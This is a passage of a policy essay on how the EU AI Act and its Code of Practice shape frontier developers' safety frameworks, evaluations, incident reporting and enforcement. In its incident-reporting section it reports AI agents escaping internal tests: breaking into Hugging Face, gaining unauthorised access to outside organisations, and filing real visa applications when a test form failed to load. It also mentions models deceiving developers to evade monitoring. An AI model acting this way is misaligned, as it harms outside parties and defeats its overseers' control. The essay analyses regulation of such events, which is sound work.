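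The criteria are not the Code's, so a low score doesn't mean a company breaks the Code. But the gap between 18% and 54% helps explain the earlier finding. Most of the practices existed somewhere in the industry, but no company had adopted them all. A signatory now has to adopt practices that it could previously skip, even if its competitors followed them.

Some of the Code's requirements went well beyond normal practice. The median score for a dedicated executive in charge of risk was zero, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail. The straightforward way to comply with the Code is to make at least one executive responsible for monitoring risk and keep that person out of research and product development. A company that does its research in California can hardly limit that role to Europe. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time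 without a clear justification. The Code's log of changes should make this harder to do quietly.

Papadatos, who co-wrote the December study and had commented on drafts of the Code, identified other gaps in July 2025. No company's framework fully covered the four compulsory risks. Anthropic's left out manipulation, and Meta's left out loss of control. Companies usually compared test results with a capability limit but did not estimate the probability or severity of harm.

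Like OpenAI, Anthropic emphasises continuity, writing that the Code's Frameworks "build upon" its own 2023 policy. This claim flatters the company, but it is true of the basic structure. Sixteen companies promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish such policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models.

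METR counted twelve companies with a published policy by December 2025, not including Mistral or any Chinese developer. To meet the EU's demand for a framework, companies like these have to do much more than write down what they already do.

### What changed after July 2025

Manipulation is probably the best risk to track to separate the EU's influence from California's. The Code makes assessing this risk compulsory, while California's SB 53 leaves it out of its definition of catastrophic risk.

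Google DeepMind (2025) added a capability level for harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025, less than two months after Google signed the Code. It attributed the change to its work with outside experts, lessons from earlier versions and evolving best practices. The current version, from April 2026, keeps that level and adds a section on governance, which the Code also covers. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls that section thin.

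In April 2025, OpenAI dropped manipulation from the risk categories in its main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework (Marchetti, *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations*). By signing the Code a few months later, the company took on a duty to assess that same risk.

Anthropic's documents provide the clearest sequence. In December 2025 Anthropic announced a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", and listed the risks it covered as cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control. By July 2026, days before the EU could impose fines, Anthropic said the framework also covered harmful manipulation. The December list may have been incomplete. But manipulation is still missing from the thresholds Anthropic lists for its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, and EU law is the most likely explanation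 for the difference between the framework and the policy.

Anthropic also says that the compliance framework applies to its frontier models, without limiting it to the versions it sells in Europe. If it tests those models for manipulation because of the Code, users in Brazil and Japan also get the tested models. Whether they are better protected depends on what Anthropic does with the results.

| Developer | Around the time of the Code | Later | Sign of EU influence |
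|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2, May 2025 | Separate compliance framework, December 2025; voluntary policy 3.3, May 2026 | Manipulation appears in the compliance framework only |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Names the Code and summarises OpenAI's EU Framework |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 2, February 2025 | Version 3, September 2025; version 3.1, April 2026 | Added manipulation soon after signing |
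| xAI | Draft framework, February 2025 | Final framework, August 2025; new version, December 2025 | Weak: the timing fits, but the latest version cites California |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework 1.1, July 2025 | Long safety report on Muse Spark, 2026 | None clear |

OpenAI refers to EU law most openly. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that it is both the document that California requires and the public summary of the Framework that OpenAI gives the AI Office. When it published this document, OpenAI (2026) added that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and went beyond current law in places.

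Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore each separated a legal compliance document from a voluntary policy, but neither has written separate policies for Europe and the rest of the world. If the EU later dropped manipulation from the Code, though, Anthropic could delete it from its compliance framework without changing its voluntary policy, which it presents as its own view of best practice.

The evidence on xAI and Meta is much weaker. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) dates xAI's framework to 20 August 2025, about three weeks after the company signed the safety chapter. But xAI had already promised a framework at Seoul and published a draft in February. Version 1.1 of Meta's framework is dated 14 July, four days after the Code came out, which is too soon for a considered response.

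Frameworks also still differed considerably. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that several developers added the risks of manipulation, misalignment or autonomous replication to their frameworks in 2025. Companies still disagreed about where to set their risk levels, how often to test, and whether a serious finding should lead them to pause development or delete the model. Only a minority covered harms such as large-scale discrimination, even though the Code requires signatories to consider them. This fits Almada and Radu's worry that companies would neglect risks to rights, but these frameworks predate the EU's enforcement powers.

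The Code may matter most when companies weaken their voluntary policies. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it was free to pause development even where its rewritten policy did not require it to, which leaves the decision to Anthropic. Under the Code, a signatory must not proceed with a model whose risks it has judged unacceptable, although it still writes the criteria for that judgment.

### Making one evaluation useful to several regulators

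If a developer reports that its model could not help a novice make a dangerous virus, an official in Canberra would need to know much more about the testing before relying on that claim. Two days of testing on the public version, which refuses most such questions, would reveal little about what a determined attacker could do with stolen weights. A month of testing on a version without safeguards, with help from biologists, would be much more reassuring.

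In February 2026, Christoph proposed a standard evaluation summary to supply this information. He wanted the AI Office to publish a template before enforcement began in August. He also wanted governments to agree on the minimum contents of an evaluation report, while each decided for itself how much risk to accept. This modest goal is probably the right one, because Australia and the EU are more likely to agree on what a report should contain than on which models are too dangerous to sell.

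Researchers at the think tank RAND proposed an EU task force on evaluation standards, organised around four aims. Tests should be sound on their own terms (internal validity), predict behaviour outside the laboratory (external validity), give the same results when repeated (reproducibility), and be usable in other jurisdictions (portability). The Code already requires the first three but not portability, which would benefit a foreign regulator most.

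Outside evaluators need standards as well. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for their independence, access to models and openness about their methods. Christoph wanted the Commission to build on it and create an accreditation process that a new evaluator could complete within six months. Few evaluators are qualified at present, and the shortage weakens the Code because a company that cannot find one is excused from outside testing.

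The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects government bodies from ten members, including the EU, the UK, the US, Japan and Kenya. At workshops in December 2025, participants moved closer to agreeing on what testers should disclose. They left open how flexible reports should be and how to assess a whole AI system rather than the model inside it. The UK, which is coordinating the network in 2026, promised guidance on best practice that year.

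When Christoph wrote, all of this was voluntary or still a proposal. Formal European standards have also been slow. Perugini reports in *Europe’s regulatory double bind* that by June 2026 the EU had not officially recognised any of the technical standards being written for the AI Act. Those standards are mainly for high-risk uses of AI, so even if they were finished, the Code would still be the main guide to testing frontier models.

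Companies have made more progress with frameworks than with test results. OpenAI already uses one public document for both the EU and California. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that developers can adapt, draws primarily on the Code and secondarily on company policies and SB 53. A developer that started from this draft would be following the EU's structure even if it was mainly concerned with California's rules.

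### Whose tests will the EU enforce?

The EU may enforce evaluation methods that other countries developed. Perugini predicts that Europe will assess AI systems mostly with methods from the countries that build them, above all the United States, because it lacks the capacity to do the work itself. He was writing about the Act's transparency rules and the assessment of high-risk systems, but the argument applies at least as well to frontier models. The outside testers that Anthropic names are all based outside the EU: the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and METR.

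The Code's wording makes such imports easy. Signatories must use tests that are at least "state of the art", which the Code defines as the forefront of research, in whatever country that is. If the British institute develops a better test for cyberattack skills, the legal standard in Europe rises without any decision in Brussels. For the security of model weights, the Code refers companies to a RAND report. The signatories also have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to promote consistent application of the Code, which gives developers another way to influence what compliance means.

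I find this view mostly convincing about methods but less convincing about power. The British institute relies on companies' cooperation and, as Prović points out, cannot enforce anything. A company can decline a British test, but if that test becomes the state of the art, the EU's Code requires signatories to do something at least as good. Users outside Europe would benefit whoever designed the test, though their governments would have more reason to consult Britain than the EU about how to test a model.

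Dependence on American testers is riskier for the EU. The US centre's mission includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies", and it could easily focus on weapons and cyberattacks and not test for manipulation. The EU would then need its own evaluators for manipulation, the risk on which its influence is currently easiest to see.

### Models that stay inside the company

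Developers use some models for their own research before release, and may never release others. Such a model could still escape human control or help build a more dangerous successor. Papadatos considers this internal use a crucial gap in the Code, because the AI Act regulates models that companies place on the EU market.

It is not settled whether the Act covers models used only inside the company that developed them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) sets out the main argument that it does. The Act's scope clause mentions general-purpose models only in connection with placing them on the market. But a recital, an explanatory passage at the front of the law, treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service. The Act's definition of putting into service includes a provider's own use, and a company normally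 has to build a model into a system before using it internally.

*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) reviews arguments on the other side. The Act exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a model reaches the market. A developer could argue that a model which only writes code for its own researchers falls under one of these exemptions. The Commission's guidance lends this some support, since it counts only some internal uses. Most frontier research also takes place in the United States, and a model that never leaves a Californian data centre may have no obvious connection to the EU.

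The Code does apply before release to a model that later goes on sale in Europe. Signatories must assess risks during development and protect unreleased weights. The Model Report must also describe how the company has used the model to develop or oversee other models, and what it plans to use to develop the model further over the next six months. The AI Office could therefore learn something about a company's internal research, but perhaps only when the model is ready for customers, after months of internal use.

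California and New York address internal use explicitly, in nearly identical terms. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they manage the risks of using models internally. This is stricter than the EU's approach, and a developer that follows it in its European offices would bring Californian practice to the EU.

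## Incident reporting: deadlines, definitions and the cases of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an internal test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. This made it a practical question whether the AI Act covers models that a company has not yet released. Other accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic have since come to light, and together these cases are the first real test of the Act's duty to report serious incidents.

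The EU's duty to report incidents involving general-purpose AI took effect in August 2025. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, only the EU and China had made such reporting mandatory. California and New York now have laws that require incident reporting, but they define incidents quite differently from the EU.

### What counts as a serious incident

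A report under Article 55 goes to the AI Office "without undue delay" and, where appropriate, to national authorities. It must cover the incident and possible corrective measures. The Commission has published a template for these reports, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that a company does not admit wrongdoing by filing one. That should help a little, since a company's lawyers will worry that a candid report could be used against it in court.

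Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these harms:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Many of these terms are vague or undefined in the Act, as DLA Piper (2025) points out, and companies have complained. If an agent corrupts a company's database and engineers restore it within a week, it is unclear whether that counts as harm to property, let alone serious harm. The definition also refers to AI systems, although Article 55 regulates models. A lawyer could use that mismatch to dispute whether the definition covers an accident with a bare model in a laboratory.

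The definition covers an incident only if harm has already happened. *AI Act Incident Notification* calls this surprising in a law otherwise based on risk, and argues that it contradicts the rules on systemic risk. If a model escapes its test environment and an engineer stops it before it reaches anyone else's computers, the definition does not cover the event, though the AI Office would presumably want to know about it.

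Signatories to the Code of Practice also promise to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and cases where a thief or the model itself copies the model's weights to the outside. None of the four harms listed in the Act refers to cybersecurity, so without this addition OpenAI would have had a much stronger argument for not reporting the Hugging Face incident.

### Deadlines in Europe, California and New York

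The Code replaces the Act's "without undue delay" with fixed periods. These start when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The signatory sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Meta has not signed the Code, so it has no fixed deadline and must report "without undue delay" under the Act.

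California's SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

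A catastrophic risk is roughly a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses much the same definitions and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline for the first report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, under the Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
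| AI Act, under the Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same |
| AI Act, under the Code | Death of a person | 10 days | Same |
| AI Act, under the Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | Same |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police |
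| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services |

The Code allows more time to report a death than a cyberattack, probably because other organisations need a warning while an attack is still spreading.

### One accident under all three laws

Suppose a Californian developer has a model large enough to fall under all three laws and sells it in the EU. On Monday 1 March 2027, the developer learns that an agent built on the model has broken into a Dutch hospital's booking system. The hospital cancels a day of operations and restores the system from backups. Nobody seems to be hurt.

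If the developer has signed the Code, it must tell the AI Office by Saturday 6 March, because this is a serious cybersecurity breach. The two-day deadline for infrastructure disruption probably does not apply, since the hospital got its system back and the disruption was not irreversible. The developer does not have to report anything in California or New York, because nobody has died or been injured, the damage is far below $1 billion, and the agent did not deceive the developer.

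On 10 March, the developer learns that a patient died because the hospital had postponed her operation. Under the Code, it must report the death by 20 March. If the developer had lost control of the agent, the American laws now apply too. The deadline is 25 March in California and 13 March in New York, which previously required no report but now has the earliest deadline for reporting the death. The developer's lawyers could more easily contest the duty to report in the United States, because the EU definition includes indirect harm, while the Californian one requires a loss of control "causing" death.

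If the hospital were in São Paulo, the developer might still have to report to the AI Office, because Article 55 does not expressly exclude harm outside the EU. But none of the three laws would require the developer to tell anyone in Brazil.

### What the definitions leave out

Gomez and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Schwab and colleagues, compared SB 53 with the AI Act and found that the two laws differ on which harms matter. California's law is built around the concepts of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, neither of which has a direct counterpart in the EU. Its duties also start with models trained on more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold.

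The Code gives a developer five days to report a serious theft of model weights, but SB 53 doesn't require a report until someone is hurt as a result. By then, the thief may have had the model for a year.

Gomez and colleagues also found three gaps in both laws. Neither requires developers to report near misses, provides a way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report, or lets a regulator treat an incident as more urgent because the harm would be irreversible. The EU definition mentions irreversibility, but this narrows the reporting duty, because a disruption of infrastructure does not count if engineers can repair it.

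The Code mentions near misses only briefly. When a signatory reports a serious incident, it should include related patterns from its monitoring, such as data on near misses. The AI Office therefore learns about the near misses after the serious incident has happened, when they are least useful as a warning.

Small related events are already common. Schwab and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute, which recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions by agents against real systems and people across ten evaluation runs. Probably few of these would be reportable on their own, but a regulator that received reports of all nineteen could see whether they came from one model or one type of test.

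GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends that governments make near misses reportable and require independent investigations of the more serious ones. It also suggests trying out safe harbours to protect companies that report early and candidly. I think safe harbours are more important for near misses than for accidents with victims, because a company gives up a great deal by reporting an event that nobody outside it noticed.

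### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, as confirmed by Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, GovAI, and Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. OpenAI had also disclosed the break-in publicly in July, and Forbes Romania had covered it by the 22nd (Pană, 2026, *Modele AI de la OpenAI au compromis, în timpul unei evaluări interne*). The filing date is unclear, so it is hard to say whether the AI Office heard before the public did, or whether OpenAI met the Code's five-day deadline.

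The case shows how much the definitions differ. GovAI reports that Californian officials did not think the break-in met their state's reporting threshold, which makes sense because nobody was hurt. New York's law was not yet in force. A San Francisco company therefore reported an accident at another American company to a regulator in Brussels, but had no duty to report it to its own state.

OpenAI filed this report either before the Commission could fine companies or just after it gained that power, because the accident took place shortly before enforcement began. That is mildly encouraging for the EU. But the break-in was already public, or was about to be, and Hugging Face knew about it, so not telling the AI Office would have hidden very little and would have been embarrassing.

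In late August, OpenAI published a longer account of what had gone wrong. GovAI considers the investigations of the Hugging Face case useful but limited, because they were voluntary and left important questions open. The AI Act does not require an outside investigation of a serious incident, or require developers to share the lessons with competitors who may be running the same kind of test.

### RubyGems and an unreported website

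On 11 September 2026, security researchers outside OpenAI published evidence that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, in May. They said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' other claims.

A week later, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal incident report. The public account came about four months after the event, before any formal report.

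Euractiv's headline calls this a failure to follow EU rules, but the article says the law is unclear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. If OpenAI is right, there was no harm and nothing to report. Even if the researchers are right, OpenAI might have had no duty to report, because a failed attempt is a near miss. The Commission would need OpenAI's records to find out which account is correct.

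OpenAI also did not report a case in which its agents had used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. Euractiv infers from the three cases that OpenAI reads "serious incident" rather narrowly. Three cases aren't many, but the inference seems fair because OpenAI reported only the accident that nobody could plausibly call minor.

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes the general problem that companies decide how, when and what to report. An official reporting duty changes this only if the regulator can find out about incidents that a company leaves out. In the RubyGems case, independent researchers helped the AI Office.

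### Anthropic's disclosures

Anthropic published its first account of break-ins by its models at the end of July, reporting that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. By 9 September, it had disclosed four such incidents, which it examined in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

Less is known about what Anthropic told the AI Office. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given documents to the AI Office. Voluntary disclosure is separate from filing a serious incident report under Article 55, and there is no public confirmation that Anthropic filed one. It may have filed without announcing it, or concluded that the Act did not apply to tests or that the harm was not serious enough.

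In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department in May and August. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the model was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form. When the copy did not load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used that instead. The department processed none of the applications and said the incident had not compromised its systems.

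Anthropic itself reported the 20 applications to the US government. SB 53 did not require the report, because nobody was hurt. It looks like the kind of voluntary report to a regulator that was hardly ever made under earlier EU laws, though it was also partly a notice to the victim, since the government had received the applications. The applications are a good example of related events that are each trivial but that a regulator might want to know about as a group.

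Afterwards, a White House task force said developers must disclose such incidents immediately, and put a defence official in charge of designing the disclosure process. American agencies also published voluntary practices for handling incidents. Anthropic's report came before this process existed, and Hoefer does not connect it to EU law.

| Case | Report to a government | First public account | Which came first? |
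|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | AI Office, under the AI Act | OpenAI, July 2026 | Unclear |
| OpenAI and RubyGems | No formal report to the AI Office by 18 September | Independent researchers, 11 September 2026 | Public account |
| OpenAI and the German-language website | No report to the AI Office | Public by September 2026 | Public account |
| Anthropic's break-ins | Documents given voluntarily to the AI Office; formal report unconfirmed | Anthropic, from July 2026 | Unclear |
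| Anthropic's visa applications | US government, with no apparent legal duty | Anthropic, October 2026 | Unclear |

### Does the Act cover accidents during testing?

The Hugging Face and Anthropic break-ins happened during tests, which has started a legal dispute over the Act's exemption for research and testing before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks the exemption settles the matter. "The AI Act very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity," he told Euronews, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). He thinks the drafters never imagined agents escaping from tests, and that it would be a stretch to say a developer had put an escaped agent into service.

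Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article by the lawyer Zhang Ying, reaches a similar conclusion: the duties in the chapter on models, including incident reporting, may never apply to a model that stays in the laboratory. Zhang considers this a gap in the law. It follows from three definitions: a provider is someone who places a model on the market, placing on the market means making the model available in the EU for the first time, and a model still in development does not count as a general-purpose model.

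The Commission disagrees, at least in part. An official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the break-in affected customers in the EU.

I find the comparison appealing as policy but weak as a reading of the law. The exemption depends on whether the company has released the model, not on where the damage occurs. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* points out that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and that limit may help the Commission more. But such testing normally means a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, and these companies did not intend their tests to reach real organisations.

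Recital 115 supports broader coverage, though neither Scannell nor the official is reported to have mentioned it. Under the recital, a provider should report when "the development or use of the model" causes a serious incident. Including development would make little sense if accidents during development could never count. Recitals help courts interpret a law but can't override its articles, so this one is useful to the Commission but not decisive.

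Whether a company must report an incident also depends on which model was involved. If the company is testing a model it already sells in Europe, the exemption for work before release helps it little or not at all. Soares reports that two OpenAI models powered the agent that broke into Hugging Face. If either was already on the EU market, the case for a duty to report is strong. If neither was, OpenAI may have filed a report that it didn't have to file.

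Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the Hugging Face accident was reportable but that future accidents may not be. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that the Act does not cover models they never release. This fits the Commission's view that some internal uses count as placing a model on the market, though that is harder to argue for a test than for an internal product that staff use every day.

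If Scannell is right, a developer could have an accident while running a test that the EU requires and have no duty to tell the EU about it. The Code requires companies to give testers the version with the fewest safeguards, which is also the most dangerous one to lose control of.

### What the Commission asked

The AI Office sent general requests for information in August 2026. According to Euronews, it later decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient and sent both companies requests about the accidents. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner for technology, said in October that the office's requests concerned security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. Constantin adds that the security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

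The pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic was public by 12 October, when Inside IT published a news agency report, *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). Virkkunen had also met the Scientific Panel, independent experts who advise the AI Office. They were concerned that many incidents might be going unreported.

In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, according to a report by the news site Rapporteur summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

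The AI Office's question about the number of incidents suggests that the reports it received under the reporting duty did not cover every incident that interested it. If they had, it would already have a count.

In early December, a spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission might treat the accidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. It could then act without first proving that a company should have filed a report, although the research exemption could still be an obstacle.

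### Local reports, shared records

An incident report is local because the law names the authority that receives it. The AI Office has OpenAI's report on Hugging Face, but a regulator in Brazil or Japan has no right to a copy, and there is no sign that OpenAI sent one. People outside the EU learned about these accidents from the companies' public statements and from independent researchers. The AI Act does not require companies to publish their incident reports, so it deserves little direct credit for what they learned.

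Detection is difficult to limit to Europe when accidents happen in a company's own laboratory. A developer does not know in advance whether an agent will end up on a server in Paris or in Ohio, so it would have to monitor all its tests to find the accidents that affect Europe. It could, however, limit its search for incidents among customers to those in Europe. The Code also asks signatories to look for incidents in places such as news reports, social media and research papers, and to tell users and others how to report problems. They must keep the documentation for at least five years.

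The 2026 cases do not yet show that this monitoring works well. According to Huxiu, safety experts found that OpenAI staff had noticed unusual communications between models during tests in May and had let the training continue. The RubyGems dispute also suggests a problem with records, since OpenAI could not confirm what its own agents had been trying to do. GovAI recommends that laws specify which data developers must preserve and require more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its developer.

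In mid-September, the same week the Commission confirmed that the RubyGems report was missing, OpenAI announced an internal framework for reporting misaligned behaviour more quickly. Such reporting would benefit users everywhere, since the same staff investigate accidents wherever the damage occurs. It is too early to say that the EU caused the change. OpenAI was also facing criticism from its own employees and outside researchers, and SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents.

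The EU's reporting duty does poorly on the three conditions for a global baseline. Companies do not send EU-style reports to governments that are not entitled to them, and even in Europe OpenAI reported only one of its three known cases. No case has yet tested a company that has not signed the Safety and Security chapter. The Code's five-day deadline could still influence companies elsewhere by forcing them to recognise a break-in quickly. To show that the deadline had this effect, a company would have to publish when it detected an incident, when it told the AI Office, and whether it followed the same internal timetable for an incident with no connection to Europe.

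## Whether the EU can make its rules bite

The EU's influence abroad depends partly on whether the AI Office can enforce the AI Act at home, because a developer that complies only on paper changes little in its actual practice that it could apply in other countries. The office gained strong legal powers on 2 August 2026 and has so far used only the mildest of them.

### From a letter to a recall

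The AI Office alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, as the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026) points out. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, considers this an advantage over the GDPR, which national authorities enforce unevenly. The powers escalate roughly as follows:

1. Ask the provider for documents and information.
2. Evaluate the model directly, if the information is insufficient or the Scientific Panel warns of a systemic risk.
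3. Require the provider to comply with its duties or to reduce a risk.
4. Restrict the model's availability in the EU, or have the provider withdraw or recall it.
5. Fine the provider.

The Commission can also fine a company early, for ignoring a request or answering it misleadingly. The maximum for every offence is 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for refusing information or access, but Article 101 contains no such limit. The company has a right to reply before it is fined, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

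The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives officials extensive power to evaluate models. They can demand source code, model weights and as much access as the developer's own employees have. They can also make the developer switch off logs that would reveal their tests, so that it can't prepare for the same ones next time. The Commission may appoint outside experts, but it must consider whether they have had a contract with any AI provider in the past year. That could rule out some of the best candidates, since few people learn to test frontier models without working with a frontier developer.

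Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can require measures against a systemic risk where its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". A developer's worrying test results may not be enough, so a shortage of evaluators would also limit the AI Office's ability to order safeguards.

The Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the rules.

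A recall would work well for a model that runs on the developer's servers, because the developer can switch off European access within hours, but badly for a model with published weights, because nobody can retrieve the copies. In either case the order would cover only the EU, so the developer could go on selling the same model elsewhere, such as in Brazil.

### The first requests

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after enforcement began, the AI Office sent providers a document headed "Simple request for information". Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers in the EU, found the request less simple than the title suggested. The office's approach had been very cooperative until then, he writes, but it now expected companies to have checked which tier they were in, prepared their documents, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply.

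Commissioner Henna Virkkunen described the questions in Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The safety questions went to some developers of the most advanced models and covered:

- how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model
- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with safety advice from outside
- how they monitor the use of a model after release

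The office also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. These companies had not published a training summary or had not answered informal questions.

Virkkunen did not name the recipients. She said the office had not written to every provider because it had been in close contact with some for months. A company that does not answer can expect a second request, and a fine if it ignores that too.

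The Commission's language became much tougher in September. Asked on 11 September about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, its spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to continue them, using its formal powers when cooperation fails. In early December the office was still assessing what OpenAI and Anthropic had told it about their accidents, and no formal proceeding or fine against any model provider had become public.

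Four months is not long by the Commission's standards. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law's first duties taking effect, but it imposed no fines during the first year. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, two years after opening the case. At that pace, an AI Act case opened in January 2027 would lead to a fine in early 2029, when the model would probably be long obsolete.

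### The price of ignoring the rules

For a company that cares only about money, complying is worthwhile when

p × F > C

where p is the probability of a fine, F is its size and C is the cost of complying. A developer with $50 billion in revenue the previous year faces a maximum fine of $1.5 billion. Developers do not publish their compliance costs, so suppose that testing, outside evaluators and lawyers cost $30 million a year. The break-even probability is 30 ÷ 1,500, or 2%. If the company sees more than a one-in-fifty chance of the maximum fine each year, it should comply.

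But the Commission rarely imposes the maximum. In July 2026 it fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. Christoph calculates that 3% of the turnover of Google's parent, Alphabet, would exceed €9 billion, so 10% would exceed €30 billion. Google therefore paid less than 3% of that maximum. The same share of $1.5 billion is only $45 million, which changes the result completely:

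| What the company avoids | Assumed saving | Break-even chance of a $1.5 billion fine | Break-even chance of a $45 million fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a training summary | $0.1 million | 0.007% | 0.2% |
| A year of evaluations and reports | $30 million | 2% | 67% |
| Delaying a major launch | $200 million | 13% | Never worth complying |

The first row helps explain why training summaries appeared so quickly once fines became possible. A summary takes so little work that even a remote risk of a fine justifies writing one. The last row is more worrying, because a safety test matters most when it gives the company a reason to delay a launch.

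A company's savings also build up the longer it breaks the rules without being fined. The company in the second row would save $150 million over five years, so the chance of a maximum fine in that time would have to exceed 10% to outweigh the savings. The procedural rules give the Commission five years from the end of a continuing offence to impose a fine. Each information request about the conduct restarts the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years.

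Rapid growth also weakens the penalty. If the developer's revenue had been $20 billion in the previous financial year, its maximum fine would be $600 million, however much it was earning by the time of the decision.

These calculations leave out the Commission's power to restrict sales. If the developer earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU, three months off the market would cost it $2.5 billion in sales, more than the largest possible fine. They also leave out damage to the company's reputation and the fact that it must still comply after paying a fine. The threat of losing the market is therefore a better deterrent than fines against breaching expensive duties, as long as developers believe the Commission would carry it out.

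### Thirty-six people

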